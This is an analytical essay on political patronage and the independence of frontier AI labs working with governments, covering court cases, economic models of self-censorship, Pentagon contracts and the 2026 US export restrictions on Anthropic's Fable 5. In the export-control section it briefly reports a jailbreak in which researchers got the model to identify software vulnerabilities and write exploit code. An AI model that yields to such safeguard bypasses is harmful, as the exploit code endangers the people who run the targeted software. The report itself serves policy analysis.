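# Political patronage and the independence of AI labs that work with governments

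## What patronage, partnership and lab independence mean

Political patronage is the practice of giving or withholding public benefits according to political support or silence, rather than merit or need. Political scientists have mostly studied it in party politics, where the benefits are jobs, housing and building contracts. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, now deal with governments closely enough for the same problem to arise. Suppose a lab's researchers find that its newest model helps untrained people do something dangerous, and the finding embarrasses a minister who has just called the technology safe. In the same month, an official in the minister's department is deciding whether to renew the lab's contract, grant its export licence or clear the model's release date. Even if nobody has threatened the lab, it may decide not to publish,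 and it may have reason to fear for the contract if it does.

A state partnership is any continuing exchange between a lab and a government, including contracts, agreements to test models before release, shared infrastructure and public ownership. The term does not imply wrongdoing, and most partnerships may well be harmless. A safety finding is a result about a model's dangers, failures or misuse that the public or a regulator would want to know. Lab independence is a lab's practical freedom to publish safety findings, refuse uses of its models and criticise policy without political penalty. The definition specifies practical freedom because a company can have every legal right to speak and still be unable to bear the consequences.

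A lab can lose one of these freedoms and keep the others. A defence contract that lets the government put a model to any lawful use limits what the lab can refuse, but its researchers can still publish. A testing agreement with a secrecy clause may keep some results from being published without affecting which customers the lab turns away. A chief executive waiting for an export licence might let the safety team publish as before and decline a surveillance customer, but stop commenting on export policy. So a lab may still publish research even if its leaders don't feel free to criticise the government.

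### A test for patronage

A decision about a lab counts as patronage when it meets three conditions:

1. Value. The decision gives or denies the firm something worth having, such as revenue, access to a market, or time.
2. Discretion. An official may grant or withdraw the benefit with few binding criteria and little review.
3. Counterfactual. The official would have decided differently had the firm's political conduct been different and everything else the same.

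Political conduct means what the firm's people say about policy, whom they support, and what they publish or withhold. The conditions cover penalties as well as rewards. If an official penalizes a firm for what it said or whom it supported, that is retaliation.

Value is usually easy to see, but discretion comes in degrees. A sealed auction with a published scoring rule leaves an official very little discretion, while a decision on whether a new model may go on sale can leave a lot. In 2026 the US government directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, a model made by the lab Anthropic. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, cloud providers, labs, intelligence agencies and White House officials appear to have improvised the process, and it remained unclear who had the authority to decide. This is evidence only of discretion, and the government's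 stated concern was a method of bypassing the model's safeguards.

The counterfactual condition requires more than a political motive, because an official who has one might have made the same decision without it. American judges have used a version of this condition since the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* in 1977. A school board had declined to rehire a teacher named Doyle and gave two reasons in writing: he had called a radio station to pass on a memorandum about teachers' dress, and he had made obscene gestures at students. The trial court ordered the board to reinstate him because the call was protected speech and had played a substantial part in the decision. The Supreme Court sent the case back, holding that the trial court should also have asked whether the board would have made the same decision without the call.

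Some invented cases show how the conditions work together. A health ministry tests two labs' models on the same patient letters and buys the one that makes fewer errors. The losing lab's founder is a loud critic of the minister. The contract is valuable and the ministry had some latitude in designing the trial, but this is ordinary procurement rather than patronage, because the lab would still have lost if its founder had spent the past year praising the minister.

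A defence agency might want a model for a purpose that the lab's usage policy forbids. If the lab keeps its policy and the agency switches to a competitor, the lab loses money, and the prospect of that loss gives it a commercial reason to give way. But this is hard bargaining, not patronage, if the agency would have dropped any supplier on those terms, even a loyal one. It would be patronage if the agency accepted the same restriction from a friendlier firm, or if officials then punished the lab by excluding it from unrelated public work. The Pentagon's 2026 conflict with Anthropic grew out of this kind of disagreement.

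The next lab's chief executive criticises export policy in a newspaper interview, and a licence that normally takes six weeks then takes five months. The licence is valuable and officials have discretion over it, but it is unclear whether the lab would have waited as long without the interview. If every applicant waited five months that season because the office had lost half its staff, the interview did not cause the delay. If competitors got licences for similar goods in six weeks, it is reasonable to suspect that it did. A message in which the official gives the interview as the reason would settle the question.

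In the fourth case, a lab's founder donates to the governing party, and six months later the lab wins a large contract. As with the licence, the sequence of events proves little, because labs able to deliver a large contract also tend to be rich enough to donate. The award is patronage if the lab's bid would have lost without the donation.

*O'Hare Truck Service v. City of Northlake* (1996, on FindLaw) is a real dispute that closely fits the test. A towing firm had been on an Illinois city's rotation list since 1965, and the city's policy was to remove firms only for cause. The mayor's campaign committee asked the firm's owner for a contribution. He refused and put up the opponent's posters, and the firm soon lost its place on the list. The Supreme Court took the allegation of retaliation as true for the purpose of the appeal and held that the constitutional protection of public employees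 against such treatment extends to contractors. In a companion case, *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996, also on FindLaw), a Kansas county ended the contract of a trash hauler who had criticised its commissioners at meetings and in newspapers. The Court protected him too, but told judges to weigh the government's interests as a contractor when the complaint is about speech. It left open whether a bidder with no existing government relationship, such as a lab seeking its first government contract, has any such protection.

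### Where the idea comes from

In the nineteenth-century United States, the "spoils system" meant public jobs in exchange for political support. Hicken (2011), in *Clientelism*, a review of the political science, reports that some scholars still use "patronage" only for jobs, while others use it for any resource that comes from public office. Clientelism is broader and also includes patrons who hold no office and pay with their own or their party's money. Scholars disagree about whether the two sides must deal face to face and whether the patron must outrank the client. Every definition includes contingency, which means that each side delivers because the other has delivered or credibly promised to.

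Hicken classifies political benefits by whether they are targeted and whether they depend on political support, and gives two examples from Southeast Asia. Thaksin Shinawatra's party in Thailand tried to win over poor rural voters by promising them cheap healthcare and debt relief. These benefits were targeted but did not depend on support, since qualified voters in opposition districts received them too. Singapore's ruling party made targeted benefits depend on support. In the 1980s the government began to count votes at roughly the level of the apartment block, and the party tied housing services to the results, so blocks that supported the opposition could expect to be last in line for upgrades.

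Voting is secret, so a party has trouble checking whether its clients voted as agreed. Aris Trantidis, in *Clientelism*, a later book with the same title, also counts businesses as clients and lists endorsements, donations and favourable media coverage among the things they give in return. Companies are easier to check because much of this happens in public. A lab's research papers, blog posts and testimony are public too, so an official who wants a lab to keep quiet can see whether it does.

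Trantidis requires an agreement between patron and client, and Hicken requires a relationship that both sides expect to continue. The three-part test drops both requirements, because an official who punishes a critic once, with no bargain before or after, has still made a public benefit depend on political conduct. The test also applies whatever the patron's motive. In a volume on party patronage, Kopecký and fellow editors report that parties now use appointments less to reward supporters and more to help them manage the state. A government that asked for a friendly director on a lab's board might likewise want control of the lab more than praise from it.

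Some writers on AI use "patronage" more loosely. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, writes that the idea of an arms race with China gives US AI firms "patronage" from their own government and possibly from others. It describes investment, subsidies, export controls and relief from regulation, the kind of support a government gives a national champion, a company whose success it regards as a national interest. Such support can distort markets and weaken oversight. But if a lab that criticises the government gets the same subsidy as a lab that flatters it, the subsidy does not meet the counterfactual condition and resembles the Thai health card more than the Singapore apartment block.

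### Neighbouring practices

In ordinary procurement, a government influences sellers through price and specifications. In regulation, it influences a whole class of firms through rules published in advance. Neither is patronage, though patronage can develop where the rules leave officials discretion. Justice Antonin Scalia, who dissented in both contractor cases, thought that detailed procurement statutes deal with favouritism better than a constitutional ban can. He added that a government that leaves some of its contracting unregulated has decided to permit some favouritism.

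Lobbying runs the other way, from firm to official. Trantidis treats bureaucratic lobbying and media campaigns as attempts to gain an economic advantage through politics, and distinguishes them from clientelism as long as the firm does not promise loyalty in return. A lab that sends engineers to explain why a testing rule is unworkable is lobbying. If its executives signal that they will praise the minister once the rule is gone, they have begun to trade loyalty for a favor.

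Regulatory capture is the easiest of these to confuse with patronage, partly because writers define it in different ways. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article, cites the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's definition of capture as the process by which "special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms". That would include the donor's contract and most lobbying. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, use a narrower definition, which requires regulation to move consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and toward the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Under this definition, the industry influences the regulator, whereas in the kind of patronage that threatens lab independence, the official influences the firm. Both can lead to a safety finding being suppressed, but they need different remedies, because protecting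 regulators from labs doesn't protect labs from officials.

Influence can run both ways in a single relationship. Georgetown Law's essay *Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive* describes the state as a "potential resource or threat to every industry". Trantidis notes that rich clients sometimes have more power than their patrons and can threaten sanctions of their own. A frontier lab is a much larger client than a towing firm, and the AI Now Institute reports that OpenAI has threatened to relocate if the US government does not give it enough support. Each case has to be examined to establish which side depends on the other.

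Nationalisation lets a government order a lab to withhold a finding without having to offer a favour in return. The Cairo Review's commentary describes nationalisation as a continuum that starts with duties to report and submit to evaluation, moves to government permission for some training runs and releases, then to classified development and priority access to chips and power, and ends with formal seizure. The author expects American labs to stay private but operate increasingly like regulated strategic infrastructure. If so, they may spend years in the middle of that range, where officials would control many things a lab needs without owning it.

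### Why the counterfactual is hard to observe

Nobody can observe how an official would have decided an application if the applicant had not given the critical interview. In a job-discrimination case, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor objected that a test of this sort "demands the impossible" (quoted in JURIST, *Mt. Healthy's Enduring Commitment to First Amendment Rights on Campus*, 2013). Courts address the problem by splitting the burden of proof. The contractor must first show that speech was a motivating factor, and under *Umbehr* it is not enough to prove that the criticism came before the termination. The government then has a defence if it can show that it would probably have ended the contract anyway.

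A government can always give an innocent explanation for keeping or replacing a supplier. The Court in *O'Hare* listed several: a city may keep a supplier for stability or to reward good work, and may replace one to stimulate competition or try somebody new. Secrecy makes political motives even harder to detect. The majority in *Umbehr* observed that the dissent's own sources placed patronage mainly in "secret and specialized contexts such as defense contracting", and some of frontier labs' government work is classified.

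Self-censorship means withholding a finding or opinion to avoid an expected penalty, without being told to, and it leaves even less evidence. If a lab says nothing and gets its licence on time, its file looks like that of a lab that had nothing to report. Hicken describes a similar difficulty with clients, whose willing and unwilling compliance can look the same from outside.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake of treating a plausible story as proof, which Carpenter and Moss say scholars of capture have long done. They give the example of an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president that the new federal railroad commission would come round to the industry's view. Writers have cited the letter ever since as evidence of capture, although it records only a prediction by one man with a stake in the matter. Carpenter and Moss also quote the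 economist Roger Noll's warning that a search for the winners from a regulation is virtually certain to find some. The same applies to contracts, since some lab will win each one and that lab will often have friends in government. Carpenter and Moss accept that they may miss real cases by requiring proof of intent, and anyone who applies the counterfactual condition has to accept the same risk.

Different kinds of evidence help with different conditions. Contracts and licensing rules are good evidence of value and discretion because they show what a lab stands to lose and how free the official is, but they show very little about motive. Court records are better evidence of motive, because litigation can force officials to produce internal messages and explain themselves, but they exist only where somebody went to court. The public record of what labs have published, refused and criticised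 covers the behaviour that patronage would change, though it leaves out findings they never published.

Statistical studies estimate what would have happened with different political ties by comparing many firms that differ in those ties but are otherwise as similar as possible. They give an average effect, mostly for older industries, and cannot show whether political ties affected a particular contract. Research on newspapers and funded science comes closer to measuring silence, because scholars can compare what people publish about a funder with what others publish on the same subject. Histories of weapons testing and national champions show how dependence builds over years, but historians tend to choose cases in which something went wrong. Evidence on safeguards also helps explain silence, because if people speak more freely once an official has less discretion, that discretion was probably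 part of what had kept them quiet.

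## Theory of how discretionary favours produce silence

A lab that censors itself has weighed the value of a finding against what it might lose by publishing it. Economists and political scientists have modelled this kind of decision for newspapers, judges and citizens, and the main ideas can be applied to labs with a little algebra.

### The decision to publish one finding

Suppose a lab has a finding that would embarrass an official. Let v be the value to the lab of publishing it, in money. This includes the trust of customers and regulators, the goodwill of researchers who want their work out, and whatever the lab's leaders would pay to do what they think is right. Let B be the value of the benefits the official could take away, q the chance of retaliation, and r the share of the loss that courts would later restore. A lab that goes by expected value will publish if

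v > q · B · (1 − r)

The right-hand side is the expected loss from speaking. Under the counterfactual condition, q includes only the extra risk that comes from publishing. The lab acts on its own estimate of q, so an official who would never retaliate can still silence a lab that expects retaliation.

Suppose, for illustration, that q is 0.1 and r is 0.5. The expected cost of speaking is then $5 million if B is $100 million, and $100 million if B is $2 billion. A lab that values publication at $20 million would publish in the first case and keep quiet in the second. It would take a 40 per cent chance of retaliation to silence the lab in the first case, but only a 2 per cent chance in the second. One hostile remark from a minister might be enough to convince a lab that the risk is that high.

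The $100 million might be the value of a single contract. The $2 billion covers everything that the same official and friendly colleagues can affect, including an export licence, a release date, work for other agencies, and sales to private firms that themselves depend on the government. So the value of a contract can be a poor guide to the pressure on a lab. If the lab turned down the contract to protect its independence, the expected cost of speaking would fall only from $100 million to $95 million. The litigation over Anthropic's exclusion from US government work provides real sums to compare with these invented ones.

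Stronger courts help only up to a point. If they restored 90 per cent of the loss instead of half, the expected cost with $2 billion at risk would still be $20 million, exactly what the finding is worth to the lab. And courts usually compensate only those who have spoken, suffered for it and sued. In *Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a city ordinance that let the mayor decide which newspapers could put their racks on public property. The Court held that such open-ended discretion leads publishers to censor themselves even if the official never abuses it. Case-by-case lawsuits cannot remedy self-censorship because it "derives from the individual's own actions", as the majority wrote in a passage quoted by the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co*. The Court therefore let the newspaper challenge the ordinance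 itself without evidence of actual censorship. But it allowed this only for laws closely connected to expression, and a procurement or export-control statute may well not qualify.

Expected value also understates the pressure on a lab that owes billions for computing power and might not survive a $2 billion loss. Such a lab may keep quiet even when v is higher than the expected cost. And v counts only what the lab gains from publishing. Most of the benefit of a safety finding goes to other people, who may want it published when the lab does not.

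A lab can also publish less than it would like without falling silent. Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025), in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, model people who choose how much dissent to express under an authority that tolerates some of it and punishes the rest. The authority is more likely to notice stronger dissent. If it punishes every offence equally, people either stay within the limit or say everything they want to. If the penalty grows with the offence and the authority misses some offences, those with the most to say may go over the limit but still hold something back. A minister is more likely to notice a press release than a paragraph in a technical appendix, so a lab in this position might publish a test result in the appendix and leave out the warning.

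### Favours that repeat

State partnerships often last for years, and a lab may care more about future favours than about the current one. Suppose a lab receives a favour worth f in every period for as long as it stays silent. Silence costs it c per period, which is the value it gives up by not publishing. Let δ be the weight, between 0 and 1, that it puts on the next period compared with this one. Permanent silence brings f − c now, δ(f − c) in the next period, δ²(f − c) in the one after, and so on, which adds up to (f − c)/(1 − δ). If the lab speaks, it keeps the favour it has already received this period, worth f, and gets nothing afterwards. Silence pays when

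(f − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ f

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives f − c ≥ f − δf, which simplifies to c ≤ δf.

*Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) derives the same condition for a different bargain, in which academics who have never met agree to give each other's conference papers inflated reviews. The paper shows that the bargain collapses if it happens only once, however much the reviewers want their papers accepted. Writing a dishonest review takes effort and carries some risk, and it cannot change what the partner writes about one's own paper. A lab that already holds an irrevocable licence is similarly tempted to speak. An official who wants lasting silence will therefore do better to offer benefits that come up for renewal than one large grant.

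The weight δ combines the lab's patience with the chance that the relationship survives. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the favour is worth $50 million a year and silence costs $30 million. The lab values a dollar next year at 95 cents, and each year the official has a 90 per cent chance of staying in post. Then δ is 0.855, δf is about $43 million, and the lab keeps quiet. If the official had only a 50 per cent chance of staying in post each year, δf would fall to about $24 million and the lab would speak, because it would expect to receive the same favour fewer times.

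A single election weakens the exchange less than this constant uncertainty does. Suppose the official has an even chance of surviving this year's vote and the usual 90 per cent chance of staying in office each year after that. The lab then has an even chance of keeping a relationship worth about $138 million, and that chance is still enough to keep it quiet. If the official is certain to go, the lab has no future favours to wait for, unless it expects the successor to continue the arrangement.

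Some evidence from Italy fits the idea that favours depend on a long time horizon. In *Tenure in Office and Public Procurement*, Coviello and Gagliarducci compared elections that mayors seeking another term barely won with those they barely lost. They checked the result against a 1993 reform that introduced a two-term limit but potentially gave sitting mayors an extra term. Longer tenure was associated with fewer bidders per auction, higher costs and more repeat awards to the same firm. This is consistent with growing collusion between officials and favoured bidders, though it doesn't show that the firms gave political support or silence in return.

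Each side also has to know whether the other is keeping its part of the bargain. This is difficult because an official sees only what a lab publishes, not what it has found, and a lab whose licence is late can't see why. The reviewers Xing and Brian study have a similar problem, because a partner who never gets assigned to a paper may have asked for it and been unlucky, or may never have asked. Xing and Brian find that if luck plays a large enough part, no rule for ending the relationship can deter cheating without also breaking up partnerships in which both sides have kept their word. By the same reasoning, an official will find it hard to run a favour exchange if a formula or an independent panel mostly determines the decision and the official can only nudge it.

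### How many labs an official has to silence

A government may have to silence several organisations that know the same thing. Besley and Prat (2005) analyse this problem for the news media in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?*. In their model, n identical outlets hold the same proof that the politician in power is bad. The outlets that report it share an audience worth a, so an outlet that reports it alone earns all of a. The politician can offer each outlet a benefit for dropping the story. Laws and courts force governments to pay such benefits in roundabout ways, so giving an outlet one dollar's worth costs the politician τ dollars. Staying in office is worth R to the politician.

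Since one report is enough to inform the voters, it is pointless to silence only half the industry. But if all the other outlets have accepted, the one that holds out could earn the whole of a. The politician must therefore offer it a benefit worth a, at a cost of τa. Every outlet is in this position, so the politician has to pay each of them as if it alone had the news. The total is nτa, and capture is worthwhile only if

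n < R/(τa)

In this model, the price per outlet stays the same as the number of outlets rises, even though each would have a smaller share of the audience, so a larger industry is harder to silence. If R is $100 million, a is $10 million and τ is 2, each outlet costs $20 million to silence. The politician would pay $80 million to silence four outlets but not $120 million to silence six.

Besley and Prat mention Peru under Alberto Fujimori, whose intelligence chief kept detailed records of his bribes and paid the media about a hundred times as much as he paid judges and politicians. He left one small cable channel unbribed, and in 2000 it broadcast a video of him bribing a congressman, which helped bring down the government. Payment need not be in cash. Szeidl and Szucs (2021) found in *Media Capture Through Favor Exchange* that the Hungarian government gave advertising to connected media,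 which covered corruption in ways that favoured the government.

How well the model fits frontier labs depends on who else knows about the danger. If a method of bypassing safeguards works on every company's models, several labs and many outside researchers can discover and publish it, so an official would have to silence all of them. But if a lab finds that its own unreleased model behaves dangerously, it may be the only organisation that knows, and therefore the only one the official has to silence.

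Besley and Prat extend their model to unequal knowledge by letting outlets choose how much to spend on investigation. Only the best-equipped outlets can uncover the most difficult stories. The politician pays off the outlets that know a story if there are few enough of them, and otherwise gives up. A lab with an unreleased result is the extreme case, because only the lab knows it. With the same invented numbers, its silence would cost $20 million and be worth $100 million to the official.

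An official could secure a lab's silence with an even smaller favour. A newspaper gains readers by breaking a story, but a lab that announces a fault in its own product may lose customers. If that loss is larger than the gain in trust, the lab has a commercial reason to stay silent and the official does not need to offer it anything. A lab that reports a weakness in a competitor's model is closer to a newspaper, since the news may win it business.

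Besley and Prat also expect media companies with other business interests to be easier to influence, because a government has more ways to reward them. For example, until 2003 the group that owned the carmaker Fiat controlled two of Italy's top three national newspapers, and it could gain from import restrictions or road building. A lab that belongs to a large technology company may be open to similar pressure through government decisions that affect its parent's taxes, competition cases or cloud-computing business.

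Governments can also offer access as a favour. In another version of the model, the politician gives news outlets exclusive interviews, which are free to give but lose value as more outlets receive them. For labs, the equivalent might be a private briefing on a coming rule. An official could use such briefings to keep one or two labs friendly, but they would be worth much less to each lab if every lab got them.

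### Why successful pressure leaves few punishments

If threats work, officials seldom have to carry them out. Suppose ten labs each have an embarrassing finding. Publication is worth $10 million to one of them, $20 million to another, and so on up to $100 million. Each lab has $2 billion at risk and expects the courts to restore half of any loss. The table shows how many would publish at different probabilities of retaliation.

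| Chance of retaliation | Expected cost of speaking | Labs that publish | Expected number of punishments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | 10 | 0 |
| 2% | $20 million | 8 | 0.16 |
| 5% | $50 million | 5 | 0.25 |
| 8% | $80 million | 2 | 0.16 |
| 10% | $100 million | 0 | 0 |

Somebody who counted only punishments would see none when the labs are completely free and none when they are completely silent.

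A threat to punish a lab works only if the lab believes it, and the lab may doubt it because an official who carries it out can lose a good supplier, be sued and get bad press. *Reputation When Threats and Transfers Are Available* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2005) explains why a powerful person might still punish a refusal. In the model, this person asks a series of targets for favours, one at a time, and each target knows what happened to the earlier ones. Punishing a refusal brings no immediate gain, but it persuades later targets that refusing is dangerous, so they give in for less. This can work even if the targets see only a small chance that the person would punish them regardless of the consequences to himself or herself.

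In one example there are ten targets. Granting the favour costs each target 3 units, and being punished would cost it 1.3. The early targets accept a payment of 1.7, which is the cost of the favour minus the punishment they avoid. The payment rises towards the end because the person making the threats has fewer future targets to impress and becomes less likely to punish. An official close to leaving office would also find it harder to make credible threats. Every target in the example gives in, so no one is punished. If some targets refuse on any terms, they are the ones punished, so a lab that an official punishes in public may be the only one that refused.

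In *Plata o Plomo?*, Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2006) describe how the guerrilla group FARC demanded the resignation of 463 Colombian mayors in June 2002. Two months later, two mayors were dead and 222 had resigned. The paper concerns private groups that pressure officials, whereas a lab would be under pressure from officials, but in both cases the payment needed to sway the target falls by the size of the threatened punishment. A lab under threat might therefore stay quiet for a favour that looks too small to explain its silence. Dal Bó and colleagues also find that groups exert pressure more often when officials have discretion over more resources, because there is more to gain.

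Daymude and colleagues prove that if people fully believe the threat of punishment, then for any population there is a policy severe enough to make everybody censor themselves, so the authority never has to punish anyone. They also simulated an authority that starts with moderate rules and adjusts them in small steps. In one run with 100,000 people, it first relaxed its rules, then tightened them gradually until hardly anybody dissented, and it did not punish on a large scale until most people already complied. When the simulated people were bold enough from the start, the authority almost never reached a repressive policy and tolerated nearly all dissent. There are far too few frontier labs for their numbers to protect them in this way, and if one or two go quiet early, the official has few left to deal with.

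### When the government depends on the lab

An official can make these threats only if the government can carry them out without serious harm to itself, and a government that relies on a few labs may not be able to. The blogger jhallard, who spent several years on the technical side of a frontier lab, argues in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that forced access to a model is a "depreciating asset", because other companies will have better models within a quarter. To keep up, the government needs the lab's next model and the one after that. Those models depend on researchers who can easily move to a competitor, and many of the most important researchers are already rich and care more about the mission than about another million dollars.

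The post illustrates this logic with an invented conflict. The government compels a lab to remove a model's refusals, and the work takes twice as long as usual. Three or four senior people leave within a month. Investors begin to worry about political risk, the lab struggles to pay for the computing power it has ordered, and the government rescues it in return for board seats and closer oversight. By the end, the government controls a company that is no longer at the frontier. Each step could turn out differently, but the scenario gives an official a reason to hesitate before punishing a lab, and that hesitation lowers q in the publication inequality.

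A lab has this leverage only if it is hard to replace. By jhallard's own account, there are three or four companies at the frontier, and they overtake one another within weeks. If so, a government that drops one may soon get something almost as good from another. Moving its systems and staff to a new supplier could still be slow and expensive, but the government's dependence on frontier labs as a group does not necessarily protect any one of them. Having more labs makes it more expensive for the government to silence them all, as in Besley and Prat's model, but also makes it easier to replace one that speaks out.

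A government's dependence on a lab probably protects the lab's freedom to refuse uses better than its freedom to publish. The damage in jhallard's story begins when employees see the government force their company to change a model. If leadership quietly shelves a finding, most employees may never hear of it, and nobody resigns. The government may also be such an important customer that the lab fears a break between them more than the government does.

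Another reason to doubt that dependence on government must lead to silence is that an agency that relies on a model for military planning or medical records needs to know when the model fails. It can demand test results, run its own tests and penalise a supplier that conceals faults. Suppose a lab would lose $400 million if the agency caught it hiding a fault, and the lab puts the chance of that at one in four. The expected cost of concealment is then $100 million. Adding the $20 million that disclosure is worth to the lab anyway gives $120 million, which is more than the $100 million expected cost of speaking in the earlier example. Such a customer can force a lab to reveal a finding it would rather hide. But the agency may be the only one to learn of the finding, especially if the contract is classified, and the official whom it embarrasses may work there.

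## Documents on what labs receive from government and on what terms

The best-known benefits that labs receive from the US government are defence contracts worth up to $200 million each. That is little to a company like Anthropic, which investors valued at $965 billion in May 2026, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Being able to sell a new model is worth far more, and the US government has used much looser rules to decide when a lab may do so than to award contracts.

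### Defence contracts

In July 2025 the Pentagon made agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. xAI's agreement started at $2 million, according to a letter that members of the U.S. Senate (2026) sent to the Pentagon's inspector general. Most of the potential value therefore depends on what officials order later, which gives a lab a reason to stay on good terms with them.

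The senators also allege that the Pentagon added xAI to the list late, despite concerns at the National Security Agency. At the time, Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for the department's AI work, held xAI shares worth between $500,000 and $1 million. He later sold them under a divestiture order and, by the senators' account, made $24 million. These are allegations, which the letter asks to have investigated. Even if they are correct, they describe a financial conflict of interest rather than patronage. To meet the counterfactual condition, someone would have to show that xAI won the award because of the politics of its owner, Elon Musk. Musk had quarrelled publicly with President Trump only weeks before the award, so a simple reward for loyalty seems unlikely.

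The terms became stricter in January 2026. In a memorandum to its senior leaders, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, told officials to put an any-lawful-use clause into every contract for AI services within 180 days. Such a clause lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose, even one that the lab's own usage policy prohibits. The blogger thezvi calls this "highly unusual language" in *A Tale of Three Contracts*. The memorandum also sets two "primary" criteria for choosing models. Suppliers must be able to deliver their newest model within 30 days of its public release, and models must do well on benchmarks of "objectivity" that officials were to write within 90 days.

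Even a lab that praises the government has to accept the clause, so the clause is not patronage in itself. The objectivity criterion leaves more room for favouritism, because an official who dislikes a model's answers about government policy could call them ideological. The memorandum also tells officials to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". That instruction weakens the argument that a government customer will always want to hear about a model's faults.

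OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the main terms of the company's late-February deal with the Pentagon for classified work. The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", though OpenAI says the contract protects three red lines against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. But the weapons clause applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control, and the clause on other high-stakes decisions has a similar limit.

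If the Pentagon relaxed its policy, these clauses might therefore forbid less. OpenAI disagrees, arguing that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today. The contract does cite the January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons in a sentence about testing, but its sentence about human control gives no date. This may soon matter because NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of June 2026, orders the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*.

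The limits on surveillance are somewhat stronger. After what The Intercept (2026) describes as widespread criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including the use of personal data bought from companies. US agencies have bought such data without warrants, so the ban may forbid something the law allows. However, it covers only deliberate surveillance. The Pentagon also affirmed that the NSA and its other intelligence agencies would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

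OpenAI may get more protection from running the system itself. It supplies the models only through the cloud, controls their safety filters and has its own security-cleared staff working with the government. It can therefore see and block some uses without going to court. The quoted clauses do not specify what happens if a filter blocks a use the Pentagon considers lawful. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms.

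These details help to show whether the Pentagon accepted a restriction from OpenAI that it had refused from Anthropic, whose negotiation and lawsuits with the Pentagon left a separate court record. On weapons, OpenAI's published wording adds little to existing law and policy, so Anthropic was probably asking for more. On surveillance, the March addition brings the two labs' terms closer together, which makes the different outcomes harder to explain by the wording alone.

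According to Crowell & Moring, NSPM-11 also directs officials to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly shown "a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. Officials may do so for default, which means the supplier broke the contract, or for convenience, which requires no fault. An official could try to apply this to a lab that keeps refusing military uses. It is less clear whether it could also cover a lab that criticises the policies in public, but a cautious lab might avoid such criticism because of the risk.

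### Civilian purchases

Civilian agencies have paid very little for some of the same products. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the whole government, announced deals with OpenAI and Anthropic under which each lab offered its chatbot to agencies for $1. The labs presumably hoped that agencies would get used to their products and bring them business later. If an official cancelled such a deal, the lab would lose almost no current revenue but might lose many future customers.

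A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, sets the political terms of civilian purchases. It directs agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. Contracts must make a supplier pay the cost of removing its model if the agency ends the contract for non-compliance, after a reasonable time to fix the problem. The order covers a model's answers rather than its maker's opinions, so a lab whose executives criticise the president can still comply. But neutrality is hard to measure, and the agency buying the model also judges whether it is neutral.

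### The June 2026 export controls

American labs do not formally need permission to release a model. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary scheme. Developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The NSA director decides which models qualify, and officials assess the models' hacking abilities through a classified process. The order says that nothing in the scheme authorises mandatory licensing. It also leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact and gives companies no rights they can enforce in court.

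Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those existing powers, the "is-informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security reports that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent one to Anthropic about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. The two products share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

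The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The letter also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

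Only part of the account of how this happened comes from people speaking on the record. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the letter arrived at 5:21pm and gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards, but said it had received only verbal evidence. Its later post, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), traces the directive to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

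At a House hearing covered by S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, declined to say whether Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the problem with the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing body. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter. A licence application normally goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments, but an is-informed letter does not need their formal approval.

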